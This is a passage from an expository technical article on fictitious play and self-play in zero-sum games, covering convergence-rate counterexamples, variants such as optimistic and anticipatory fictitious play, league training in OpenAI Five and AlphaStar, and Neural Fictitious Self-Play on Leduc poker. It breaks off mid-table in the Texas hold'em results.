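The third step slows convergence. The best score rises only at switches, which become rarer over time in ordinary rock-paper-scissors. Switches remain more frequent in Wang's game because the blocks keep undoing one another's progress.

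The kth stay in a block lasts about 108k² rounds and raises the best score by about 4k. After k stays, the players have played about t = 36k³ rounds and the best score is about 2k². The gap is then roughly 4k²/(36k³) = 1/(9k), which shrinks like t^(−1/3).

Both players choose the tenth action in the first round and never again. Its payoffs give the other nine actions their starting scores, with tiny offsets that prevent later ties. Wang found the payoffs between blocks by writing down the equations that the timing has to satisfy and searching for a solution by brute force.

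In simulation, the gap after t rounds is about 0.36 × t^(−1/3), so reaching a gap of 0.01 takes about 47,000 rounds, compared with 18,000 in ordinary rock-paper-scissors. Reaching 0.001 takes about 47 million rounds, compared with 1.8 million.

### No single rate covers every game

In November 2026, Abernethy and colleagues extended the result to arbitrarily slow polynomial rates. For every whole number k ≥ 2, they constructed a game with (k + 1)² − 5 actions per player in which the gap shrinks like t^(−1/k). For example, the game has 11 actions per player for t^(−1/3), 20 for t^(−1/4) and 76 for t^(−1/8). Again, there are no ties after the first move. The proof is formalised in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

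Each new game contains the previous one as a block, and play runs through longer and longer stretches of that block. One new action's score overtakes the others exactly when a stretch is complete. Play then moves to two groups of "reset" actions. The first group pushes the old actions' scores down, and the second brings them back up to the pattern that the next stretch needs. Going from k to k + 1 takes 2k + 3 new actions. Keeping several copies of the old game at every step, as Wang's design does with rock-paper-scissors, would make the number of actions grow exponentially.

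It follows that no single polynomial rate covers all zero-sum games. No fixed γ above zero guarantees that the gap shrinks at least as fast as t^(−γ), because any game in the family with k greater than 1/γ is a counterexample. This holds even if each game can have its own constant. Robinson's bound still gives each individual game a polynomial rate.

The construction came out of exchanges with ChatGPT and Gemini, which first produced a game with a t^(−1/4) rate. A team at Google independently reached a similar result with an AI system.

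Two questions remain open. The first is how slowly fictitious play can converge for a given number of actions without adversarial tie-breaking. With n actions, the exponent in this family is about 1/√n, while Robinson's bound allows one as small as 1/(2n − 2). The second is how to characterize, in general, the games in which Karlin's rate holds.

### Worst cases and typical games

These games are carefully engineered, and it isn't clear that results about them apply to games people want to solve. In the 11-action example that Abernethy and colleagues print, the setup payoffs run to about 3 million, while no other payoff exceeds 7.5. If we rescale all payoffs to lie between −1 and 1, the gap is eventually about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ × t^(−1/3). On that scale it drops below 0.01 in just over 200 rounds, long before the slow rate takes over. In their 20-action example, the first full phase of the construction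 alone takes about 10⁶⁷ rounds. Abernethy and colleagues say that the extreme numbers come from cautious choices in the proof and may not be necessary. Wang's game has much less extreme numbers, and its slowdown appears early enough to simulate on a computer.

In random games, the evidence favours Karlin's conjecture. Daskalakis and Pan drew payoffs uniformly between 0 and 1 and saw a rate of about t^(−1/2). Markakis and Santorinaios report the same rate for ordinary fictitious play and note that the conjecture is still open for random games. But games with independent random payoffs aren't typical either. Poker and Go are highly structured, and we can't tell from random games or the counterexamples how fast fictitious play converges in games with that structure. The counterexamples rule out a general guarantee at Karlin's rate, but they don't show that fictitious play is usually slow.

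### Variants meant to go faster

Smoothed fictitious play with a falling temperature guarantees Karlin's rate in every zero-sum game, because each player's regret grows no faster than √t. Several newer variants are designed to converge at a rate of 1/t while still using pure best responses.

In **anticipatory fictitious play**, each player predicts the opponent's next action under ordinary fictitious play, adds it to the opponent's history, and responds to the updated history. Cloud, Wang and Kerr, who proposed the method in 2023, proved that it has the same worst-case bound as ordinary fictitious play and converges at a 1/t rate in certain classes of games.

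**Optimistic fictitious play** uses a prediction that takes less computation, that the opponent will repeat their latest action. Each player counts that action twice when choosing a response. In rock-paper-scissors, with the same start and tie-breaking order as in the earlier trace, the players play rock, paper and scissors in strict rotation from the sixth round on, and their averages are then exactly uniform after every third round. In 2025 Lazarsfeld, Piliouras, Sim and Skoulakis proved that total regret stays bounded, which means a 1/t convergence rate, but only for games where each player has two actions.

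**Almost greedy fictitious play**, from Markakis and Santorinaios, changes the step size η, which ordinary fictitious play sets to 1/(t + 1). A larger step shrinks the gap faster as long as the best responses stay the same, so the method tests different values of η and uses the one that gives the smallest gap.

A fully greedy version can get stuck. In rock-paper-scissors, if both players start with rock, the best first step is ⅔ of the way towards paper. Paper and scissors are then equally good responses. If the tie-breaking rule picks paper again, any further step widens the gap, so the best step is zero and the strategies stop changing. The "almost" in the name refers to a small minimum step, δ, that moves play past such ties. However, this minimum step also makes the gap level off eventually. In rock-paper-scissors with δ = 10⁻⁴, it levelled off just under 0.01.

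Markakis and Santorinaios state a 1/t rate for this method, but with a game-dependent constant that they could not bound. The constant depends on how large the best response's lead over the next-best action is relative to the gap. That lead approaches zero whenever two actions are about to tie, which happens constantly in fictitious play, so the theorem can't be used to predict how many rounds a given game needs. Their experiments are more convincing. In random games with 50 and 500 actions per player, the gap shrank roughly like n/t, where n is the number of actions. In a 50-action game, the method reached a gap of 10⁻⁴ in about 4 seconds, while ordinary fictitious play took 195 seconds.

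### When every round is a training run

With a small payoff table, a round of fictitious play takes microseconds, so a million rounds take seconds. But fictitious play doesn't require a table, only a procedure that returns a best response. Wang notes that this has allowed researchers to extend it to large games and neural networks. In such games, finding a response can take a full run of reinforcement learning. If one run takes a day, the 10,000 rounds that Karlin's rate requires for a gap of 0.01 would take 27 years. Reaching the same gap would take 2,700 years at t^(−1/3) and about 270,000 years at t^(−1/4).

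A project limited to 100 rounds would get a gap of about 0.1 at Karlin's rate, 0.22 at t^(−1/3) and 0.32 at t^(−1/4), again ignoring constants. With so few rounds, the constant probably matters as much as the exponent.

The variants also compare differently when best responses take up most of the computation. Anticipatory fictitious play needs a second best response per player in each round, so it saves computation only if it more than halves the number of rounds. Almost greedy fictitious play has to measure the gap at many trial step sizes, up to about 50 per round in the paper's implementation, and each measurement requires new best responses for both players. Optimistic fictitious play needs no extra responses, which makes it the most attractive of the three for large games, even though the proof of its speed covers only the smallest ones.

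## Self-play against current and past versions, and leagues of agents

The latest copy of the learner is the opponent that takes the fewest resources to train against. It requires no archive of old networks or tally of past play, and it is always about as strong as the learner. TD-Gammon learned backgammon this way. In effect, this is fictitious play that uses only the most recent round.

### Training against the latest copy

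In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that plays an exact best response to its latest copy cycles forever from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each version wins every game against the version before it, so a chart of those win rates would look like steady progress. But each version also loses every game to the version two steps back, and its exploitability stays at 1. The learner overwrites itself, so it has no average strategy to use instead.

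Reinforcement learning agents shift their action probabilities a little at a time, in whichever direction currently increases their reward, rather than jumping straight to a best response. This makes the cycling smoother but doesn't stop it.

Matching pennies is the simplest case. Let x be the row player's chance of showing heads minus their chance of showing tails, and let y be the same for the column player. The row player wins xy per game on average, the column player wins −xy, and at equilibrium x and y are both 0. If each player takes a step of size η in the direction that raises their own winnings, the new values are

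x′ = x + ηy and y′ = y − ηx.

Squaring and adding gives

x′² + y′² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²).

Each round therefore takes the players further from equilibrium, unless they start exactly there. With η = 0.1, they circle the equilibrium about once every 63 rounds, and each lap is 37% wider than the last. If the row player starts at 55% heads and the column player at 50%, one of them is playing a pure strategy after about 470 rounds. With η = 0.01, each lap is still 3% wider than the last. The players stay on a closed loop only if they adjust continuously.

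Cheung and Piliouras (2019), in *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization*, proved that something similar happens in almost all two-player zero-sum games. They studied multiplicative weights, which plays each action with probability proportional to exp(εW), where W is the total payoff the action would have earned so far. This is smoothed fictitious play with a temperature of 1/(εt) after t rounds, so its randomness fades faster than in the version with guaranteed low regret.

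Their proof follows a small cloud of starting points through the space of running totals, rescaled by ε.

1. As long as every action keeps at least some minimum probability, each round multiplies the cloud's volume by at least 1 + cε², where c depends on the game and on that minimum. The volume therefore grows exponentially.
2. With payoffs between −1 and 1, no rescaled total can change by more than ε in a round. The cloud has to fit inside a box whose sides grow only linearly, so its volume can't keep growing exponentially.
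3. Some of the starting points must therefore lead to play in which an action's probability falls below the minimum.

The only exceptions are games in which each player has an action that is best whatever the other does. The growing volume also makes play chaotic. Two runs that start a tiny distance apart are twice as far apart within O(1/ε²) rounds. Shrinking ε like 1/√t, as regret-minimising algorithms do, does not remove the drift.

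The average strategy can converge to equilibrium even if the last iterate ends up close to a pure strategy. Regularisation, which pulls each player back towards a reference strategy, can stop the cycling. Cheung and Piliouras's theorems apply to payoff tables with exact payoffs, not to neural networks that learn from sampled games, so they explain why a network might cycle but don't predict that it will.

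### Skill and cycles

TD-Gammon evidently didn't cycle through the same strategies. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo et al., 2019) splits a game into two parts to explain when self-play against the latest copy works. Let φ(v, w) be the payoff to agent v against agent w, for example v's chance of winning minus one half. In a symmetric zero-sum game, φ(w, v) = −φ(v, w).

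- A game is transitive if every agent has a rating f and payoffs are differences in rating: φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w).
- A game is cyclic if every agent's average payoff over all opponents is zero, so that wins against some agents always come with losses against others.

Every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one. Each agent v has a rating f(v), the average of its row in the payoff table. The transitive part of v's payoff against w is f(v) − f(w), and the cyclic part is the remainder.

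Suppose that A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 65% of the time and C beats A 65% of the time. In percentage points above an even chance, the table splits like this, with the transitive part first in each sum:

| | vs A | vs B | vs C | Row average (f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 30 = 10 + 20 | −15 = 5 − 20 | 5 |
| **B** | −30 = −10 − 20 | 0 | 15 = −5 + 20 | −5 |
| **C** | 15 = −5 + 20 | −15 = 5 − 20 | 0 | 0 |

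If the payoffs had only the transitive part, A would be the best response to every opponent, and latest-copy self-play would find A and stay there. With the cyclic part included, the best response to A is C, the best response to C is B, and the best response to B is A. The ratings are a poor guide to good play here, because A has the highest rating but a player at equilibrium chooses C half the time and A and B a quarter of the time each.

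Like Elo ratings, the split is sensitive to duplicate players. Adding a second copy of C to the table makes every row average zero and the game purely cyclic. Whether a game looks "mostly transitive" therefore depends partly on how the players were sampled.

In a transitive game, the agent with the highest rating f does best against everyone, so in principle the choice of training opponent makes no difference. In practice, an agent learns little from a fixed weak opponent. Under the Elo formula, a small improvement raises the win probability of a player who already wins 99% of games about 25 times less than it would in an even match. The main advantage of self-play against the latest copy is that it keeps the match even.

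Self-play against the latest version relies on the assumption that a version that beats its predecessor also beats all the earlier ones. In a cyclic game, improving against one opponent means doing worse against another. Balduzzi and colleagues' standard example is the disc game, in which agents are points in a disc and v's payoff against w is v₁w₂ − v₂w₁. In this game, an agent that takes gradient steps against its latest copy spirals outward in the same way as the players in matching pennies.

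Balduzzi and colleagues also ran experiments on two highly cyclic games about dividing up limited resources. One was Colonel Blotto, in which players secretly distribute ten coins over three areas and the player with more coins in an area wins it. The last agent from self-play did worse than the populations from all three rival methods, one of which trained each new agent against a uniform mixture of the earlier ones, much as in fictitious play. When they instead compared all the agents self-play had produced with the other populations, the gap narrowed in one game, and in Blotto self-play even slightly outperformed two of its rivals. So at least in Blotto, self-play had found useful strategies, and its results suffered because they were discarded.

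### The spinning top

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, proposed that the games people actually play share the shape of a spinning top. Height represents skill, and the width at each height represents the number of different styles at that skill level that beat one another in cycles. The top is narrow at both ends and wide in between because there are few ways to play perfectly and few ways to lose to everybody.

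They proved that the middle can be extremely wide. Suppose each player can send the other n bits of information through their moves while both can still win or lose. Then for any table of wins and losses among 2ⁿ strategies, there are strategies that produce those results. Each strategy encodes its own number in its opening moves, reads the opponent's number, looks up who is supposed to win and plays accordingly, losing on purpose if necessary. In tic-tac-toe, this works for any table of 47 strategies. In Go, where players can encode their numbers by placing stones on their own half of the board, it gives a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies.

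Nobody plays like this, and the theorem doesn't show that the game gets narrower towards the top. Czarnecki and colleagues supported that claim with measurements on eight small board games, including Connect Four, tic-tac-toe, and Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards. For each game, they built roughly 1,000 agents from standard search algorithms, varying the search depth and random seed and making some of the agents try to lose. They played all the agents against one another and sorted them into layers. The top layer contains the strategies in the equilibrium of the full payoff table, the next contains those in the equilibrium of what remains, and so on. The layers were largest at medium strength and smaller among both stronger and weaker agents.

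For the ninth game, StarCraft II, they used results from 900 agents in DeepMind's AlphaStar project. The shape was similar, but they warn that it reflects AlphaStar's training more than StarCraft itself. Each agent had trained to beat the earlier ones, which had never trained to defend themselves against it, so the early agents looked as if they were trying to lose.

Some games don't have this spinning-top shape. In Blotto, the layers keep growing as play gets stronger, because a strong player has to randomize over more and more arrangements. Kuhn poker, a toy game with three cards, looked similar. This exception matters because good poker depends on bluffing at random even at the highest level. The spinning top probably describes games like Go, where both players see everything, better than games with hidden information.

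The shape determines how many opponents a learner needs in training. In one idealised game, every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, and cycles occur only within layers. A program keeps a population of k strategies and repeatedly replaces one of them with a new strategy that beats all k. The new strategy must come from the population's highest layer or above, and it must come from above once the population contains every strategy in that layer. So the program keeps reaching higher layers if k is at least the size of the widest layer it still has to pass through. With k = 1, it can cycle within a single layer forever.

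Czarnecki and colleagues tested this on their sampled games, starting from the weakest agents and always adding the weakest newcomer that beat the population on average. Small populations got stuck in cycles, but above a critical size, training reached the best strategies in almost every case. A single agent was enough in a game with pure Elo ratings, while no population size worked in the disc game.

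Engineers have no simple way to find the critical size without searching the entire game, so they can't use this result to decide how many opponents to keep. It does suggest that imitating human experts first, or adding search, might reduce the number because the learner starts at a higher skill level, where the top is narrower. Later attacks on superhuman Go programs showed that agents in the narrow part can still be exploited.

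### Sampling past versions

The usual remedy for cycling is to save old versions of the learner and use some of them as opponents. If the learner plays all of its past versions equally often, it trains against their average strategy, as in fictitious play.

In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) trained simulated humanoid and four-legged "ant" robots against current and past versions of their opponents. When each robot trained against its opponent's latest version, one side soon got ahead and the other couldn't recover. Training against randomly chosen old versions was more stable. To find out how far back to go, they trained four agents for sumo wrestling, each with a different window of past opponents, and played them against one another at many points during training.

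| Training opponents | Humanoid: won | Humanoid: lost | Ant: won | Ant: lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Latest version only** | 25% | 53% | 34% | 41% |
| **Latest fifth of the history** | 40% | 40% | 36% | 42% |
| **Latest half** | 63% | 17% | 36% | 41% |
| **Whole history** | 35% | 54% | 50% | 32% |

Training against only the latest version gave the lowest win rate for both the ant and the humanoid. For the humanoid, sampling opponents from the whole history was hardly better, and sampling from the latest half was much better than either. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a humanoid with a random policy can't stand up, so practising against it teaches nothing, while a randomly moving ant on a small arena is still a fair opponent. Fictitious play weights all past strategies equally, which is harmless when best responses take no time to compute but wastes training time when an agent has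 to learn by playing games against hopeless opponents.

Past versions of a learner may also behave much like the current one. Bansal and colleagues noticed that agents trained for a long time did well against their usual opponents but badly against agents trained from a different random seed. They also trained three policies together, each playing against current and past versions of all three. This clearly helped the humanoid but made little difference to the ant.

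### OpenAI Five

OpenAI used a similar mixture on a far larger scale for Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. OpenAI Five, the program described in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), played 80% of its training games against its current self and 20% against past versions. OpenAI included the past versions to prevent "strategy collapse", in which an agent forgets how to handle most opponents because beating its latest copy requires only a narrow set of skills.

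The program saved a new past version every ten training iterations and gave it a score q equal to the highest in the pool. It then drew past opponents with probability p proportional to exp(q). Whenever the current agent beat opponent i, that opponent's score fell by

0.01/(N pᵢ),

where N is the number of opponents in the pool. After a loss, the score stayed the same. Dividing by pᵢ corrects for the fact that some opponents come up more often than others. On average, each score falls in proportion to how reliably the current agent beats that opponent, however rarely the two meet. Versions that no longer pose a challenge therefore drop out, and versions that still win stay in.

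Berner and colleagues compare their method to fictitious play, but their program learns its own distribution over past opponents and takes gradient steps instead of computing best responses. They also deploy the latest policy rather than the average. Robinson's theorem covers none of these differences, so the evidence for the method is its results.

In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions, Team OG, 2–0, with 17 of the game's 117 heroes available. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days, partly to see whether unusual tactics could beat it consistently. It won 7,215 of 7,257 games. Its opponents abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, but it still won 99% of the games that were played to the end. Its 42 losses were to 29 teams, so some teams beat it more than once.

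After OpenAI Five beat the world champions, the team trained a new agent called Rerun from scratch with the final version of their code, using about a fifth of the computation. Rerun beat the final OpenAI Five more than 98% of the time. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, OpenAI Five's exploitability is 0.96 or higher, where 1 is the worst possible. Rerun was a stronger player and wasn't trained to attack OpenAI Five, so the result doesn't reveal a particular weakness. But it shows that an agent can beat world champions and still be highly exploitable.

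### The AlphaStar league

A learner's past versions play only strategies the learner has already used. If none of them exploits a particular weakness, more games against them won't reveal it. For the strategy game StarCraft II, DeepMind therefore trained other agents to find such weaknesses.

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, called the result a league. All its agents began as copies of a network trained to imitate human players. There were twelve learners: three main agents, one for each of the game's three races, three main exploiters and six league exploiters. Frozen copies of all of them joined a growing pool of opponents. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) and *Minimax Exploiter* (2023) describe how the roles differ:

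| Role | Trains against | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| **Main agent** | Current main agents and the whole pool | Become the final player |
| **Main exploiter** | The current main agents, and sometimes earlier versions of them | Find weaknesses in the main agents |
| **League exploiter** | The whole pool | Find weaknesses shared by the entire league |

An exploiter doesn't have to play well in general. Once it wins often enough or has trained for a set time, a copy joins the pool, and the main agents have to learn to counter it. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* adds that the exploiters are periodically reset to the imitation network so that they look for a new weakness rather than only refining the old one. A main exploiter is in effect the same tool that Timbers and colleagues used to put a lower bound on exploitability, but used during training.

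The league also replaced fictitious play's equal weights with prioritised fictitious self-play. If agent A beats opponent B with probability x, then A meets B with probability proportional to f(x), where the usual choice is

f(x) = (1 − x)ᵖ.

A larger exponent p concentrates training on the hardest opponents. Suppose A beats three past opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. With p = 2 the weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so A plays about 1%, 28% and 71% of its games against them. The alternative f(x) = x(1 − x) favours opponents of about equal strength, and here would give 18%, 50% and 32%. This function is useful for an agent that would otherwise lose nearly every game and learn little.

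Equal weighting rewards a good average result, whereas prioritised weighting pushes the agent towards beating every opponent in the pool. *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023) describes this as the main agent's goal in league training. In a strongly cyclic game, no single pure strategy can beat every opponent. If the pool contains rock, paper and scissors and the agent currently plays rock, most of its games will be against paper. That pushes it towards scissors, after which most of its games will be against rock. The method has no general guarantee against cycling, and it relies on the game having a large enough transitive component for the agent to keep improving.

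Vinyals and colleagues tested the components separately in a simplified setting with one map and one race. Main agents trained by plain self-play reached a high Elo rating but were more likely to lose to their own past versions than agents that also trained against those versions. Adding exploiters raised the main agents' rating and improved the league's results as a population. This fits the data that Czarnecki and colleagues analysed, in which cycles began to appear among AlphaStar's agents only once exploiters joined the league.

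AlphaStar's final agents reached Grandmaster level with all three races and ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. Training used 32 of Google's specialised TPU chips for each learner, and *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the extra roles add significantly to the computation required. *TStarBot-X* (2020) tried to follow AlphaStar's design with one main agent and four exploiters, but generated data at 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed and had to develop more efficient methods of league training. Simpler mixtures are still in use. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) trains a poker agent against a league of strong opponents, a set of deliberately flawed players and a long record of its own past versions.

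None of the sumo, Dota or StarCraft projects measured the exploitability of its final agent. Bansal and colleagues compared their agents with one another, and the other two teams relied mainly on ratings and games against people. The teams could have found a lower bound on exploitability by training a new opponent against the finished agent. AlphaStar's exploiters were trained in a similar way against the main agents while those were still learning. Their wins show that the main agents had weaknesses at the time, but not how many remained when training stopped. Games against people are also a limited test, because people have little time to study the program and can't play millions of practice games against it.

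### Self-play at scale in driving simulators

Recent work on driving has returned to the simplest form of self-play, without a league. In Gigaflow (Cusumano-Towner et al., 2025), a single policy controls every vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist in a simulated town and learns without human examples. *SHRED* (2026) explains that the agents behave differently from one another mainly because of extra inputs to the shared network. Gigaflow's drivers covered more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents in which they collided or left the road.

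This success is consistent with the theory, because driving isn't a zero-sum game. Drivers mostly share the goal of getting past each other without crashing, so cycles are much less of a problem for self-play against the latest copy. Varying the copies' behaviour also provides some of the diversity that a population would. At least in this kind of game, scale and randomisation seem to be a workable substitute for an archive of past opponents.

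Self-play poses a different problem in driving, where copies of one policy can settle on conventions that work among themselves but that nobody else follows, such as which side of the road to keep to. *SPACeR* (2025) identifies divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play drivers on real roads, and rewards the policy for staying close to a model of human driving. Gigaflow's figure of 3 million kilometres doesn't address this problem, because the other road users in that test were also trained by self-play.

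In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), a team that hopes to run such a policy in Tartu reports that similar drivers, trained with a different simulator and several major changes to the method, fell short of Gigaflow's performance. The approach is also spreading to harder versions of the task. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) extends it from lists of nearby objects to camera-like images as inputs, and *TerraZero* (2026) points out that Gigaflow used only synthetic maps and gave all its road users the same dynamics.

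## Fictitious self-play with neural networks

Fictitious play's guarantee applies only to the average strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, three counts of how often each move was played are enough to record that average. A poker strategy has to specify how to act in every situation the player could face, and averaging even two such strategies takes some care.

### Averaging strategies with several decisions

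An information state is everything a player knows when it is their turn to act. In poker, this means their own cards, the public cards and the bets so far. A player with 100 information states and two actions in each has 2¹⁰⁰ complete plans, or about 10³⁰, and each plan needs its own row in the payoff matrix. A behavioural strategy, which lists the action probabilities at each information state, needs only 100 numbers.

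Averaging two behavioural strategies' probabilities at each information state gives the wrong mixture of the strategies. Suppose a player must decide whether to bet and, if the opponent calls, whether to bet again. Strategy 1 rarely makes the first bet but always follows it up, and strategy 2 usually makes the first bet but never follows it up. The player flips a coin before each hand to choose between them, and the opponent always calls.

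| | Bets | Bets again, having bet once | Bets twice in a hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strategy 1** | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| **Strategy 2** | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| **Coin flip between them** | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| **Probabilities averaged state by state** | 50% | 50% | 25% |

A player who has just bet is probably using strategy 2, so a second bet is unlikely. State-by-state averaging does not account for this and produces five times as many double bets as it should.

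Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver (2015), in *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games*, corrected the average by weighting each strategy by its probability of reaching the state. Let w₁ and w₂ be the weights of the two strategies in the mixture, and let π₁ and π₂ be their action probabilities at some information state. Let x₁ and x₂ be the probabilities that a player using each strategy makes all the earlier choices that lead there. Only the player's own choices count, because the cards and the opponent's actions affect both strategies equally. The correct average at that state is

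(w₁x₁π₁ + w₂x₂π₂) / (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂).

For the second bet in the example, this is (½ × 0.1 × 1 + ½ × 0.9 × 0) / (½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0.9) = 0.05/0.5, or 10%. The formula works for any player who never forgets what they have seen and done.

In fictitious play, the newest best response enters the average strategy with weight 1/(t + 1) after t rounds. If its choices never lead to a given state, the average strategy at that state stays the same. If they do, the average there moves a fraction 1/(tx + 1) of the way towards the new action, where x is the probability that the old average's own choices lead there. After 99 rounds, at a state where x is 1%, the average moves about halfway to the new action, although the new best response has an overall weight of only 1/100.

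Heinrich and colleagues called this algorithm full-width extensive-form fictitious play, or XFP. Each iteration works backwards through the whole game to find each player's best response, then updates the average strategies with the formula. XFP is equivalent to ordinary fictitious play on the enormous matrix, so it converges in the same games, but the work per iteration grows only in proportion to the size of the game.

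They tested it on Leduc hold'em, a poker game that Southey, Bowling and colleagues (2005) designed for *Bayes' Bluff* to keep the strategic elements of Texas hold'em at a manageable size. The deck has six cards: a jack, a queen and a king in each of two suits. The two players each put one chip in the pot and receive one private card. After a round of betting, the dealer turns up one public card, and a second round follows. Raises are two chips in the first round and four in the second, with at most two raises per round. If neither player folds, a player whose card matches the public card wins. If neither card matches, the higher card wins, and equal cards split the pot.

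Heinrich and colleagues ran XFP for 400,000 iterations and compared it with a 1996 version of fictitious play that averages strategies state by state. In five runs of each, the older method gave erratic results, while XFP reliably got much closer to equilibrium.

### Learning from sampled games

XFP still has to visit every state of the game in every iteration, however unlikely the state is. Heinrich and colleagues' second algorithm, fictitious self-play, replaces both halves of the iteration with learning from sampled games.

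Finding a best response becomes a reinforcement learning problem. When the opponent's average strategy is held fixed, a standard algorithm can learn to maximize reward against that strategy.

The program can learn the average strategy by imitating its past strategies. It plays the same number of complete games with each one and records which action it took in each information state. The frequencies in this record are already weighted correctly, so the program doesn't need to calculate reach probabilities. In the betting example, 1,000 games with strategy 1 reach the second decision 100 times, and the player bets again every time. Another 1,000 games with strategy 2 reach it 900 times, and the player never bets again. The record therefore contains 100 second bets out of 1,000 decisions, which is the correct 10%.

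With five minutes of computation, XFP clearly did better on ordinary Leduc, but it learned more slowly than the sampling method on a version with 60 cards. The sampling method also did better on a game equivalent to the last betting round of limit Texas hold'em. That game has about 10 million states but only around 4,000 information states. When an expert supplied realistic beliefs about which hands each player was likely to hold, the sampling method reached an exploitability of 0.055 in 30 seconds, while XFP was still above 0.13 after 300. (Heinrich and colleagues report the full duality gap, so their figures are 0.11 and 0.26.) XFP did no better with these beliefs than when every hand was equally likely, because it spends the same effort on every state, while sampling concentrates on the hands that come up.

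### Neural Fictitious Self-Play

These first experiments stored the average strategy as a table of counts. Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, replaced the tables with neural networks, which can generalise to situations they have never seen. They called the method Neural Fictitious Self-Play, or NFSP. Every player has two networks and two memories:

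- The **value network** estimates how much each action will earn. Choosing the action with the highest estimate gives the approximate best response. This network trains on a memory of recent play.
- The **average network** outputs a probability for each action. It trains on a memory of the player's own past best-response actions and learns to imitate them.

Training then repeats the following steps, with all players learning at once.

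1. Before each game, each player decides at random how to play it. With probability 0.1 it follows its value network, apart from an occasional random action for exploration. Otherwise it follows its average network.
2. After each move, the player stores the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation in the memory for the value network.
3. If the player is following its value network in this game, it also stores the situation and the action in the memory for the average network.
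4. At regular intervals, the value network trains on a random batch from its memory by Q-learning. The target for each action is the reward that followed plus the highest estimated value in the next situation, according to a slightly older copy of the network.
5. The average network trains on a batch from its own memory, raising the probability of the actions recorded there.

Q-learning suits this design because it can learn about the best action from games in which the player took a different action, including the games it played with its average network. The average network means the player doesn't have to store every past network.

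Fictitious play weights all past best responses equally, but a memory of fixed size can't hold all of them. A memory that discards its oldest entries would represent only recent play. Reservoir sampling instead keeps a random sample of the entire history. Once a memory of N entries is full, the nth record enters with probability N/n and replaces an entry chosen at random. Every record so far then has the same chance, N/n, of being in the memory. In Leduc, N was 2 million, so after 20 million records, each would have a 10% chance of being in the memory, whether it came from the first minute of training or the last.

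The probability of 0.1 in step 1 is called the **anticipatory parameter**. Each player follows its value network in a tenth of the games, which gives its average network best responses to imitate. It follows its average network in the other 90%, so that its opponent can learn a best response to its average strategy, as fictitious play requires. A parameter of 0 would leave the average networks with nothing to imitate, while a parameter of 1 would make each player respond to the opponent's latest strategy rather than to its average.

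Heinrich and Silver also justify the mixture theoretically. The opponent's average strategy always moves towards its current best response, so a mixture of 90% average and 10% best response roughly forecasts where the average is going. Jeff Shamma and Gürdal Arslan showed in 2005 that responding to such a forecast can make fictitious play more stable, provided the parameter suits the game. Anticipatory fictitious play uses the same idea.

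### Results on Leduc poker

NFSP steadily approached equilibrium on Leduc with a hidden layer of just 64 neurons, and larger networks did better. NFSP reached an exploitability of 0.06 chips a hand, compared with about 2.4 for random play. XFP typically needs about 1,000 iterations to reach the same level. This comparison doesn't show which method is faster, since each XFP iteration passes through the whole game and NFSP only samples it.

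The scale of the 0.06 figure is slightly uncertain. Heinrich and Silver define exploitability as the average payoff of best responses, which is half the duality gap. But they also say that an exploitability of 2δ means neither player can gain more than about δ, which fits the full gap better. If 0.06 is the full gap, the average best-response payoff would be 0.03.

Heinrich and Silver compared NFSP with a deep Q-network (DQN), the algorithm that had learned to play Atari games at human level. DQN is equivalent to NFSP with the anticipatory parameter set to 1, so that players always follow their value networks. They tried twelve combinations of settings and kept the best. DQN's strategy was highly exploitable, which they expected, because it always takes the same action in the same situation and good poker requires randomness. They also trained a second network to record DQN's average behaviour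 without influencing play, but that average didn't approach equilibrium either.

The result for DQN's average shows that recording an average isn't enough. Heinrich and Silver's explanation is that DQN's games are too similar to one another and cover too few situations. In NFSP, the slowly changing average network generates most of the games, so the training data change slowly too.

They then altered one component of NFSP at a time:

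| Change | Result on Leduc |
|---|---|
| Average network trains on a sliding window of recent actions | Diverged |
| Anticipatory parameter of 0.5 instead of 0.1 | Stopped improving early |
| Reservoir that favours recent actions | Noisy performance |

The sliding window fails much as training against recent copies does, because the learner does not retain its older strategies. Heinrich and Silver suspect that with a parameter of 0.5, the forecast extends too far ahead for play to remain stable.

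Two further experiments used XFP, which allowed exact control of the errors. With a constant weight on new best responses, rather than one that shrinks as 1/t, exploitability levelled off but did not diverge. Adding noise to the best responses slowed progress, but exploitability kept falling at every noise level tested. So fictitious play seems to tolerate errors in the best response fairly well, at least in Leduc, and to be more sensitive to how the average is formed.

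Leduc is a limited test. Rudolph and colleagues object that playing it well requires near-exact probabilities for a few situations that recur constantly, whereas in a large game most situations are new to the player.

### Limit Texas hold'em

Heinrich and Silver also applied NFSP to two-player limit Texas hold'em. Earlier poker programs shrank the game by using expert knowledge to group similar hands. NFSP received only the cards and the betting history, encoded as 288 numbers, and its networks had four hidden layers.

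The final test was against the three best programs from the 2014 Annual Computer Poker Competition. NFSP lost to all three, by these amounts in thousandths of a big blind per hand, each with a margin of error of about 9:

| Opponent | NFSP's result |
|---|---|
| **escabeche** | −52.1 |
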